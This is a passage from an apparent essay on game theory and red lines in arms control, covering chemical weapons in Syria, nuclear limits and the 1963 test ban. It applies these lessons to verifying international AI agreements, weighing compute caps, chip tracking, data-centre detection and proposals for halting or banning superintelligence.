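A categorical rule can also fail when violations are rare and well hidden, because mistakes are then common compared with violations. Suppose violations occur on 2% of occasions instead of 20%, and each state is still wrong 5% of the time. Most apparent violations are now false alarms, and a state that sees one can be only about 30% sure that the other has seen it too. To get back to roughly 80%, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

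Some scales fall between these extremes because they have only a few steps. Hoffman and colleagues consider violations that come in ten equally likely levels, with errors of up to one level. A state whose reading is the first level past the line is 67% sure that the other's reading is also past it, and a state one level lower is 33% sure, so a line can hold if *p* is between 0.33 and 0.67. With twenty levels and errors of up to two levels, *p* has to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The payoffs in the table would narrowly support a line on the ten-level scale but not on the twenty-level one.

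As Yoeli and colleagues note, making the steps finer has the same effect as making the errors larger. If errors were always smaller than a step, everyone would read the same level, and the scale would work as well as a category. But this is true only if the violations themselves come in steps. Treaty drafters don't create such steps by considering only powers of ten as limits on training compute, because developers can still train models with any amount in between.

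Governments may have more reason to punish a massacre than a single killing. When Hoffman and colleagues added a benefit from punishment that grows with the harm, they found that a numerical line can hold if the benefit grows fast enough. But only one line can hold, and the payoffs determine where it is, so governments cannot put it where they think the harm becomes unacceptable. The same is true if violations cluster closely around an average size, and in the simulations that line was also unstable.

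### Whether people think in categories

Yoeli and colleagues looked for this logic in people's judgments. They gave 501 online participants in the United States and Canada short stories that varied the size of an offence. In one, police executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, and the country's allies were considering sanctions. Participants judged one execution much more harshly than an unfounded rumour of executions, but their judgments hardly changed between one execution and ten. They also thought a failure to respond would encourage more killings by about the same amount, whatever the number of victims.

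Size mattered somewhat more in a story about an invaded island. Support for defending it rose a little as its population grew from 1,000 to 10,000. The increase was about a third of the difference in support between defending the island and trying to seize a similar one that belonged to someone else.

These results may instead arise because each participant saw only one version of each story, and someone who reads about three executions has no reason to think of three as a small number. A second experiment, with 578 people, partly addresses this. Another player had chosen a fair or an unfair die, and the roll could cost someone either 25 or 50 cents. Participants could pay to punish that player or, if their own money was at stake, to escape the game. The size of the loss affected what they would pay to escape more than what they would pay to punish, while unfairness affected both.

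Both experiments show that people have the intuitions the theory would explain, but they do not test the explanation itself, because no participant had to match another punisher's decision. People may simply find categories easier to notice and remember. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some part, but doubt that it accounts for decisions that governments weigh carefully. Their example is the battle of Iwo Jima, where Franklin Roosevelt's advisers argued for using gas but the United States did not.

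### When a numerical limit can work

Numerical limits are common inside countries. Hoffman and colleagues mention the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sues companies whose emissions push pollution above a set level. The agency doesn't need to coordinate with other enforcers, because its payoff from suing doesn't depend on whether anyone else sues. Numerical limits can also hold if the punishers commit in advance to punishing violations or can observe them without error.

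A threshold on a scale is also easier to enforce when everyone sees the same information. Hoffman and colleagues imagine Harvard students who wear flip-flops only when a large public thermometer reads 95 degrees or more. Everyone can see the thermometer, so each student knows what reading the others have. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that France and the United States could similarly enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to meeting at the United Nations and reviewing all the estimates together.

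The draft does not discuss inspectorates, but its argument implies that one could serve as the thermometer in an arms agreement. Suppose two states agree to punish a government if an inspectorate reports that it killed more than 1% of its civilians. If the reported figure is 1.01%, each state knows that the other has read the same number and can expect it to punish. If the figure is 0.99%, neither expects punishment. This holds even if the figure is wrong, because both states rely on the same one. For this to work, governments would have to act on the published figure even when their own intelligence suggested another, and no party could have the power to block the report.

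The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 set a numerical limit but had no inspectorate in its last years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The negotiators listed the banned existing missiles by name, including the Soviet SS-23, although Soviet officials put its range at about 400 kilometres. An inspector who found an SS-23 therefore did not have to work out how far it could fly. For new missiles, however, legality depended on range.

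In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied this. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said Russia had tested the missile to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then to shorter distances from a mobile one. In January 2019 Russia put the missile's range at 480 kilometres, 20 below the treaty's limit. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. The treaty's commission consisted of the parties, so no neutral body could publish a range, and the United States kept much of its evidence secret. The NATO allies did not jointly declare Russia in violation until December 2018, more than four years after the first accusation. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

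The allies' delay is what the theory predicts when states lack a common signal. But by the American account the missile flew far beyond the limit, so the dispute was not over a small measuring error. Because the limit was numerical, Russia could admit to having the missile and still deny the violation by claiming a shorter range. A ban on all ground-launched cruise missiles would have ruled out that defence, but it would also have covered shorter-range missiles that the parties had chosen to allow.

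### Syria and the chemical weapons norm

The line against chemical weapons was categorical, yet the response to Syria's use of them still faltered. President Obama's own warning to Syria in August 2012 was less than categorical, since he said his red line was seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used. In June 2013 his government concluded that Syrian forces had used them on a small scale, and promised more support to the rebels. On August 21, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

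The British House of Commons voted against military action eight days later. France was still willing to strike, but Obama decided to ask Congress for approval, and Congress never held a final vote. Russia and the United States instead agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, which the UN Security Council endorsed in Resolution 2118. *The ethics of diplomatic criticism* treats this as a gain for the norm. It quotes the US secretary of state praising the resolution as the first joint declaration that using chemical weapons threatens international peace and security.

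Noise does not explain much of what happened. Russia accepted that somebody had used chemical weapons but blamed the rebels. On September 16, after the British vote, UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to say by whom. A quicker and fuller report might have helped, but many British members of parliament opposed a strike whatever other countries did. In the model's terms, *a* was no longer greater than *c* for Britain, so it preferred to abstain even if its allies punished.

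Even if each state would join a punishment when it expected the other to join, both may clearly see a violation and still not punish it, because each expects the other to stay out. This is one of the game's two equilibria, as in the stag hunt, and in the other both states punish. The Commons vote gave Washington a reason to expect less help. The theory therefore shows that a clear line makes joint punishment possible, but it does not predict that states will punish.

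Hoffman and colleagues defend Obama against critics who asked why he threatened force over chemical weapons when he had done little as Syria's government killed roughly 100,000 civilians by other means. They argue that governments can sustain a norm against chemical weapons more easily than one against killing too many civilians, and that the chemical weapons norm still saves some lives. The response to Syria partly supports their argument, because the gas attacks led to a threat of force and a disarmament agreement, and the much larger number of other deaths led to neither.

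Later events also show that a single published finding can let willing states know that others have seen the same thing, but cannot make a state punish an ally. In 2016 investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) publicly held Syrian forces responsible for three chlorine attacks. Every member of the Security Council had the report, but in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions that the United States, Britain and France had proposed, as *Responding to chemical weapons violations in Syria* recounts. The OPCW can urge its own members to impose sanctions but cannot authorise force. Some governments and regional bodies, including the European Union and the Arab League, penalised Syria separately.

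Some of the public support for the norm may also be weaker than it looks. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2021), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, used list experiments, in which people do not have to reveal their answer to a sensitive question. One group reads a list of harmless statements, another reads the same list plus a sensitive one, and everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the second group's average is 0.3 higher, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement. If only 15% say so when asked directly, the other 15% are hiding their view. In three such experiments, between 10% and 17% of Americans misreported their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly.

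In the model, people's private opinions matter less than how others expect them to act. Someone who privately approves of chemical weapons but condemns them for fear of disapproval still adds to the pressure on a violator. That person may not support a costly military strike to enforce the norm, though, so a government that relies on ordinary polls could overestimate public support for one. The fear of disapproval also depends on people not knowing how many others privately approve of the weapons. If that became common knowledge, fewer people would hide their approval, and governments would have less reason to expect one another to punish the next attack.

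## Four weaknesses of red lines, and whether a crossing can be seen

Syria crossed a line that everyone recognised, but a state that wants to get past a red line usually has quieter options. A red line is a boundary that a state declares in advance, with a threat to respond if anyone crosses it. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) studied how challengers find gaps in these lines and then act quickly, leaving the other side to accept the result or escalate. He found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 were aimed at places where ownership was unclear, such as an island between two countries. He also found that taking such places was less likely to provoke a war. This second finding matters because the first would prove little on its own if most of the territory that states wanted was unclear anyway.

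He and Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, later applied the theory to states seeking nuclear weapons and described four weaknesses of red lines. A line is arbitrary if neighbouring lines look about as good, so that a state can cross it by a little, and then by a little more. It is imprecise if its exact position is unclear, which lets a violator deny crossing it. It is incomplete if it leaves open another route to the same goal, and unverifiable if it can be crossed in secret.

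### How states got round nuclear lines

In 1984 President Reagan drew an arbitrary line for Pakistan, warning its government not to enrich uranium above 5%. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from the 0.7% found in nature to about 5% for most power reactors and usually about 90% for weapons. Reagan's officials would have had trouble explaining why 6% deserved punishment if 5% did not. Pakistan passed 5% within a few years, but American aid continued until 1990.

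The percentages also give a poor idea of how much work remains. Natural uranium contains about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 5% contains 19, at 20% it contains 4, and at 60% it contains fewer than one. Ignoring losses, a state that has reached 5% has already removed about 86% of the unwanted atoms, and a state that has reached 60% has removed more than 99%.

Pakistan might have escaped punishment even if the line had been better, because the United States needed its help to supply the rebels fighting Soviet troops in Afghanistan. From 1985, American law also set a categorical line, allowing aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents kept certifying this, despite growing doubts, until after the Soviet army left.

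A ban on a "nuclear weapons program" is imprecise because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. American policy toward Iran had this problem in 2012. *The Thin Red Line* (Tandler 2012) reports that officials said Iran must not acquire a weapon but did not define acquisition, although 90% enrichment was a possible indicator. Israel had used a similar ambiguity in the 1960s, when it promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, told American officials in 1968 that a weapon Israel had neither tested nor announced would not count as introduced, but the Americans thought that having the weapon was enough.

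A ban on testing alone is precise but incomplete, because a state can build bombs without testing them. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, still gives several reasons to take such a line seriously. Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from a distance and can hardly mistake what it means. A country that has tested once may also need a long period of trial and error before it has a weapon it can deliver. Israel built an arsenal without an acknowledged test. Lebovic suggests that this case may be unique, but South Africa also built six bombs without a confirmed test, and later dismantled them. Tests also did not always bring a strong response. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful, and other governments reacted much more mildly than they did to its military tests in 1998.

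A ban on designing a nuclear weapon is hard to verify. A design team needs computers, conventional explosives and a few buildings, and inspectors who measure uranium may never come across the team. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, so they may have taken four years to find out.

### Choosing a line for Iran

Brewer and Miller (2021), in *A Redline for Iran?*, asked which Iranian nuclear advances the United States should threaten force to prevent. At the time, Iran was enriching uranium to 60% and could probably have made enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in about a month. One option was a line at 90% enrichment. This is also a number on a scale, but states usually choose that level for weapons, it has few civilian uses, and inspectors can measure it by sampling at an enrichment plant. A line at building a finished weapon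 would have given diplomats more time, since Iran would probably have needed another year or two to make one that fitted on a missile. But inspectors were not tracking that work, and the United States might have learned of it too late.

The main objection is that a state can treat any declared line as permission to do everything short of it. In 2012, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a line for Iran at roughly one bomb's worth of uranium enriched to 19.75% (Singh 2012, *Defining Our Red Lines*). Iran stayed below that amount, partly by converting some of the uranium for reactor fuel, but it kept installing centrifuges that would have let it enrich uranium faster.

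Iran also gained most of what it needed for a weapon without enriching uranium to 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The United States had not publicly committed itself to a line at 90%, so nobody knows how Iran would have treated one.

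Singh thought that red lines helped diplomacy and made war less likely, because each side would know what the other could not accept. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, are more cautious because an adversary can ignore a declared line, and the government that drew it must then carry out its threat or look weak. Public threats can also make the adversary more determined to resist. Governments can make it less tempting for an adversary to stop just short of a line by attaching smaller penalties to earlier steps, but they must then agree on and enforce several lines.

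Lebovic objects to the whole debate because these lines measure what a country can do, which is weak evidence of what it intends. Japan has large stocks of material that could be used in nuclear weapons, but few governments expect it to build them. His objection applies less to AI to the extent that the danger is losing control of a system, since a developer with good intentions could still lose control. It remains relevant to deliberate misuse, and to whether a government that stays within a limit plans to leave the agreement later.

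### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Tests in the atmosphere were easy to detect. The United States had discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 when one of its aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. Underground tests were harder to detect because seismologists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake. American negotiators therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors.

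The talks stalled over how many visits to allow each year. The United States had asked for about 20 and by early 1963 had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered three. Neither number was an obvious stopping point. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also believed an American negotiator had said two to four would be enough, but the negotiator remembered saying eight to ten. Khrushchev thought he had met an American request and that the Americans had then raised it. A compromise of five might not have saved the treaty, because the two sides also had not agreed on how inspectors would work or how large an area they could search.

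In July 1963 the three governments gave up on a full ban and agreed within two weeks to prohibit nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty needed no inspectors because each government could monitor the others from outside their territory, by collecting debris and using ground and satellite instruments. The ban also depended on where a test took place, so the negotiators didn't have to choose a numerical limit.

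But visibility was not enough to produce an agreement. In 1959 President Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, and in 1962 the Americans and British offered a treaty much like the final one. The Soviet Union rejected both. Fear of radioactive fallout, the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's quarrel with China probably helped change the outcome.

According to Lebovic, American critics worried that the Soviet Union would cheat by testing in deep space, or suddenly resume atmospheric testing after American laboratories had declined. The larger problem was that the treaty permitted underground testing. Both superpowers went on to test hundreds of weapons underground, so the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop them from improving their arsenals. France and China did not sign, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

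The 1963 line was much easier to check than a later limit on underground tests. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to keep these tests below 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but many seismologists thought the officials were misreading the signals, which travelled more strongly through the rock under the Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries agreed to let each other take measurements on site.

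### Why inspection can reveal too much

Khrushchev said that inspectors would be spies, and his concern had some basis. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off in monitoring. Inspectors must learn enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they learn may help its rivals attack it. Suppose a state might be hiding one banned missile in any of 100 similar buildings on a military base. To have a 90% chance of finding it, inspectors must search 90 of the buildings, and by then they have mapped most of the base.

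One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspections that could show that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons could also reveal how his security forces protected him. If a state can allow enough inspection to satisfy its rivals without exposing itself in this way, an agreement is possible. Otherwise, both sides may prefer to keep arming, even though it is more expensive. But the trade-off is hard to measure in advance, and a state that intends to cheat can always say that it is protecting its security.

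In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the problem is worse for some technologies. It depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. A missile silo has no civilian use, so a photograph may be enough. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer. If the technology is also widespread, they have to enter many companies and military sites that have nothing to do with a violation. Agreements are hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

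AI largely meets both conditions. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a hospital's software, and a data centre may serve banks and intelligence agencies at once. A register of data centres would also give an enemy a list of targets in a war. Much therefore depends on which activity an agreement covers.

### What one state can see of another's AI

Proposals for AI share the four weaknesses. A cap on training compute at 10²⁶ FLOP is arbitrary, much like a 5% limit on enrichment, and incomplete because better algorithms can make a model more capable without additional compute. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal co-authored by Dan Hendrycks, calls for states to deter one another from pursuing "destabilizing AI projects". *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the proposal does not define this line precisely, although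 Hendrycks later gave automated AI research as an example. That example is more specific, but automated research is harder to see from outside than a large data centre.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide checking an agreement on computing hardware into three tasks: tracking newly made chips, finding existing ones, and ensuring that operators do not use known chips for forbidden work. Across eight existing proposals, they found more attention to the third task than to the other two.

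Production of the most advanced chips is the easiest activity to monitor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that these chips require, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could count chips at the factories and follow each one to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could halt production as a last resort. They do not assess whether governments would be willing to halt it, or how Washington and Beijing would check each other's domestic enforcement. A state that makes its own chips can also avoid the customs checks that would reveal imports.

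Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in, though, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips may remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

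Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. The table, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions, shows how this clue disappears as facilities shrink. Sizes are given in Nvidia H100 chips, and the last column assumes each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed.

| Chips | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
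|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | About a month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | About 8 years |

A facility near the limit of reliable detection could therefore reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month and 10²⁶ in less than a year. The limit is uncertain because it comes from one open-source project, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that wants to hide a data centre can make the search harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a state could build underground, release the heat into a large body of water, or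 place the facility inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A site with 100 chips is hard to distinguish by its electricity records because it uses about as much power as any one of millions of ordinary businesses. Earthquakes posed a similar problem for the test ban. If software examined the records of a million businesses and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have to rule out a thousand innocent buildings.

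Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Inspectors could count the chips in declared facilities and install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could instead report their rough location by measuring how long signals take to travel to known servers. This would reveal less about a facility than a visit, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

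To detect a forbidden training run in a known data centre, inspectors have to learn what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator records how it has used its chips and shows that too little time is left unexplained for a violation. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, which is 24 million chip-hours. At the speed assumed in the table, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million chip-hours, so the operator must account for at least 17 million, or 71%. If developers can spread one run across ten such data centres, the operators must account for all but 7 million of their 240 million chip-hours, or 97%.

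Inspectors would also need to check that the records are true. They could repeat a sample of the declared work, but this requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the code and data. Scher and Thiergart see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links, but external links that are only fast enough to send text to users and too slow for efficient training with other groups. Inspectors could confirm this without reading any code, which eases Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Scher and Thiergart think governments could verify many agreements, even ones needed soon, if they allowed enough physical access. But most of the technical methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

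Algorithm research leaves even less for outsiders to detect. A small team can work on an idea with modest computers, and its experiments may look like ordinary software development. The main sources of evidence are interviews, employment records and whistleblowers. Wasil and colleagues point to the American programme that pays people who report securities fraud. It gave three whistleblowers $83 million after they exposed misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch. But a Chinese or American researcher who reports a secret state project risks prison, and a government can keep the team small so that fewer people are able to report it. Outsiders could therefore have little confidence that no such research is taking place.

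A ban on AI systems that do AI research would be somewhat easier to check if the systems needed many chips, because inspectors would know where to look. They would still have to distinguish AI research from other uses of the same model. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, inside a secure data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. That requires far more access than counting chips, and it would not reveal any copy already outside the data centre.

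Governments that want a line they can check soon would probably start with chip production and large data centres and leave algorithm research largely uncovered, much as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model, so a violator can eventually train one in a building too small for satellites to identify. The 1963 treaty did not have this problem, because getting better at underground testing did not make it easier to hide a test in the atmosphere. To keep an AI agreement working, governments would have to lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improve, and each reduction would make violations harder to detect.

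## Where to stop when nobody knows where the danger begins

Inspectors can check whether a state has stayed below a line, but they can't tell whether the line is low enough to be safe, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it could escape human control or help someone start a pandemic. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty that he and colleagues at MIRI were drafting, Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see it.

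Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where warming beyond some unknown threshold might cause a sudden disaster such as the collapse of the polar ice sheets. Their experiments suggest that people cooperate much better when they know where the threshold is.

### Why a known threshold helps

Cutting pollution is usually a prisoner's dilemma, because each country pays for its own cuts and shares the benefits with everyone. A threshold beyond which catastrophe occurs can change this. Suppose the other countries have cut their emissions enough that your country's share would just keep the world on the safe side. Making your cuts would then prevent the catastrophe, so it is in your interest to make them. If the others do nothing, your cuts can't prevent the catastrophe, and you may as well save the money. The game therefore has two equilibria, like the stag hunt, and the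 countries need only coordinate on the better one. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, concludes that the threat of catastrophe then enforces the agreement.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could add to a common pool by buying up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each member of the group received 5 cents for every chip in the pool, but lost €15 if the pool held fewer than 150 chips. The instructions did not mention climate change.

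If the other nine members contribute 15 chips each, your 15 cost you €6 and prevent you from losing €15. Contributing one chip fewer would save you 95 cents but cause the loss. If the others contribute nothing, you cannot reach 150 alone, and each chip costs you more than the 5 cents you get back.

In another version, the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200. Once the pool holds 100 chips, each further chip costs you €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to you, and the chip also pays you 5 cents, while the ten members together gain €2. The group would do best to contribute all 200 chips, but each member would rather leave the €1 chips to the others, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

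The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When they knew the threshold, eight of the ten groups reached it, and the other two each failed because one member gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, nine of the ten groups gave so little that catastrophe was inevitable, and the tenth only reduced its probability to 93%. The average group contribution fell from 151 chips to 77.

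Uncertainty about the damage did not have this effect. When the threshold was 150 and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided the loss, since even €10 is far more than the cost of the last chip needed. Two governments that expect an AI catastrophe to be terrible may therefore not need to agree on how terrible it would be. This does not help with a government that expects no catastrophe.

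Before contributing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding. Groups facing an uncertain threshold proposed higher totals than the others and then gave about half as much. In these groups, 82% of members gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known. Only 29% proposed 200 chips, the one total sure to be safe. Questionnaire answers suggest that many thought a lower target would be more believable and so draw larger contributions from others. Barrett and Dannenberg see a similar pattern in climate talks, where governments adopted a target of 2°C and then pledged too little to meet it.

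### How much uncertainty is too much

The effect of uncertainty depends on its size. If the threshold may lie anywhere within a range of *R* chips, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/*R*. The chip is worth €15/*R* plus 5 cents to the person who contributes it, which is more than its €1 price only if *R* is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared five ranges, some narrower and some wider than this, with ten groups for each.

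| Threshold, in chips | Value to the contributor of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Members who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 (if it completes the total) | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the third row, where the range was only ten chips wider, no group avoided it.

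These students made a single decision, whereas governments can watch one another for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, therefore had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40, and everyone lost 90% of their remaining money if the group's total contributions fell short of a threshold. Groups had an average chance of avoiding the loss of 90% when they knew the threshold was $120, and 42% when it could be anything from $0 to $240. The difference is still large, but much smaller than in the one-shot game.

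Some groups started with the wide range and learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132. Their chance of avoiding disaster was 61%, but with only ten groups the improvement was not statistically significant. Contributions of $22 each would have guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Most gave around $20 each, which left roughly an even chance of disaster. A less precise warning, which narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, did not help.

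In both experiments, the players had small, equal sums of money, knew the range within which the threshold lay, and had no treaty for punishing anyone who gave too little. Governments have larger stakes and more means of enforcement, but they know much less about the threshold. Contributions to the pool in the game also add up, whereas a single AI project might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The same reasoning applies when one project is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that each further step in AI capability is worth 1 to the government that takes it, and that a catastrophe would be a loss of 60 to each of two governments. If the danger is equally likely to begin at any of the next 100 steps, each step adds one percentage point of risk, or an expected loss of 0.6 to each government. A government would take the step because it gains 1, although the combined expected loss is 1.2.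 If both governments knew that the danger began somewhere within a particular range of 20 steps, each step in that range would add five percentage points of risk, or an expected loss of 3 to each. A government would then stop at the edge of the range even without a treaty.

Researchers cannot give governments such a range for AI. A treaty would therefore need a stopping point that states can recognise without knowing how far away the danger is.

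### A complete halt

A halt spares governments from estimating how much more development would be safe. It would come too late only if developers had already passed the danger point.

The online essay *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* argues that a halt is also easy to rally around. As a policy spreads, people pass on slightly different versions of it, and interested parties add exceptions that suit them. MIRI's slogan "Shut it all down" has no terms to adjust, so anyone who hears a garbled version can work out the original. If the slogan were "Shut it down only when models show signs of deception," supporters would have to agree on what counts as a sign. Supporters of a cap on training compute have to explain why they chose a particular number.

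One reader of the essay objected that ideas usually spread for other reasons, such as how well they fit what people already believe, and that people start coordinating around them afterwards. The slogan also stops being simple once somebody writes a treaty. The draft that Scher presented has 16 articles and allows small training runs, so it needs a numerical limit on compute. "Shut it all down" may help governments agree that they want to stop, but their negotiators would still have to choose numerical limits.

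A halt is like giving all 20 chips in the chip game. The laboratory results are discouraging, since only two of the 100 players who faced the widest range did that. But those players could each give a little less than they had promised without clearly breaking a rule. Under a halt, a government that begins a large new training run has plainly broken the agreement and can expect its rival to start one too. If both governments believe this, each chooses only between stopping and racing, as in Carlsmith's model, where stopping can be an equilibrium.

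The cost of a halt gives states a strong reason to resist. Scher compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which governments agreed to phase out in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. The CFC market was then worth about $10 billion, while the chip designer Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion when he spoke in August 2025. Annual sales and share value are not directly comparable, and Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger. Many people in the industry would also lose income and status. The industry is divided on slowing down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead.

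The essay on Schelling points proposes "Only One Org" as an alternative to the halt. Governments would merge the leading laboratories, or replace them with a public one, and forbid everyone else to work on the most advanced AI. One is as distinctive a number as zero, and there is no equally obvious reason to choose three or four organisations. Researchers could keep their careers, and member states would share in the results. As more states joined, the rest would have more reason to follow. A single organisation might also be easier to shut down later, since only a few people would have to be convinced.

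But according to the essay, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that such a body would stop when it saw evidence of danger. Large organisations often come to treat warning signs as normal. The United States and China would also have to agree on where to put the organisation and who should run it, which could be harder than agreeing that nobody may build the technology. And the organisation would still have to decide when to stop without knowing where the danger begins.

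### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is narrower than a halt. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

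The institute said it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A public list of names does this better than a private survey because each signatory can see who else has signed and knows that the others can too. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to the Center for AI Safety, they include five Nobel laureates and public figures from both the left and the right. In the institute's own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

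Governments can learn from the signatures what many people think, but not what other governments will do. The statement also does not avoid the problem of the unknown threshold, because it permits AI that falls short of superintelligence, and a developer may not be able to tell beforehand which training run will produce superintelligence. A ban may therefore have to start well below superintelligence, and the statement does not specify where.

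The conditions for lifting the ban also leave open who would judge whether scientists agree, and which country's public has to approve. A government that wanted to resume development could cite its own scientists and its own polls, and a rival that expected this might start preparing early. But a government that hopes to have superintelligence eventually may accept only a ban that can be lifted.

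A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and other American lawmakers unveiled in September 2026 would remove this uncertainty by making the ban permanent, according to Maura Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). But American legislation alone could not stop China. In mid-November, about 150 protesters gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a treaty between the two countries. One of them said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does, according to enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race*. On December 2, Sanders called in the Senate for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, Mint reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

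### A freeze at the present frontier

A freeze sets the limit at the level AI has already reached. Existing systems may stay in use, but nobody may build anything more capable. A comment on the essay about Schelling points suggests a version called an "AI summer", in which developers would pause fundamental research and concentrate on making good use of the AI they already have.

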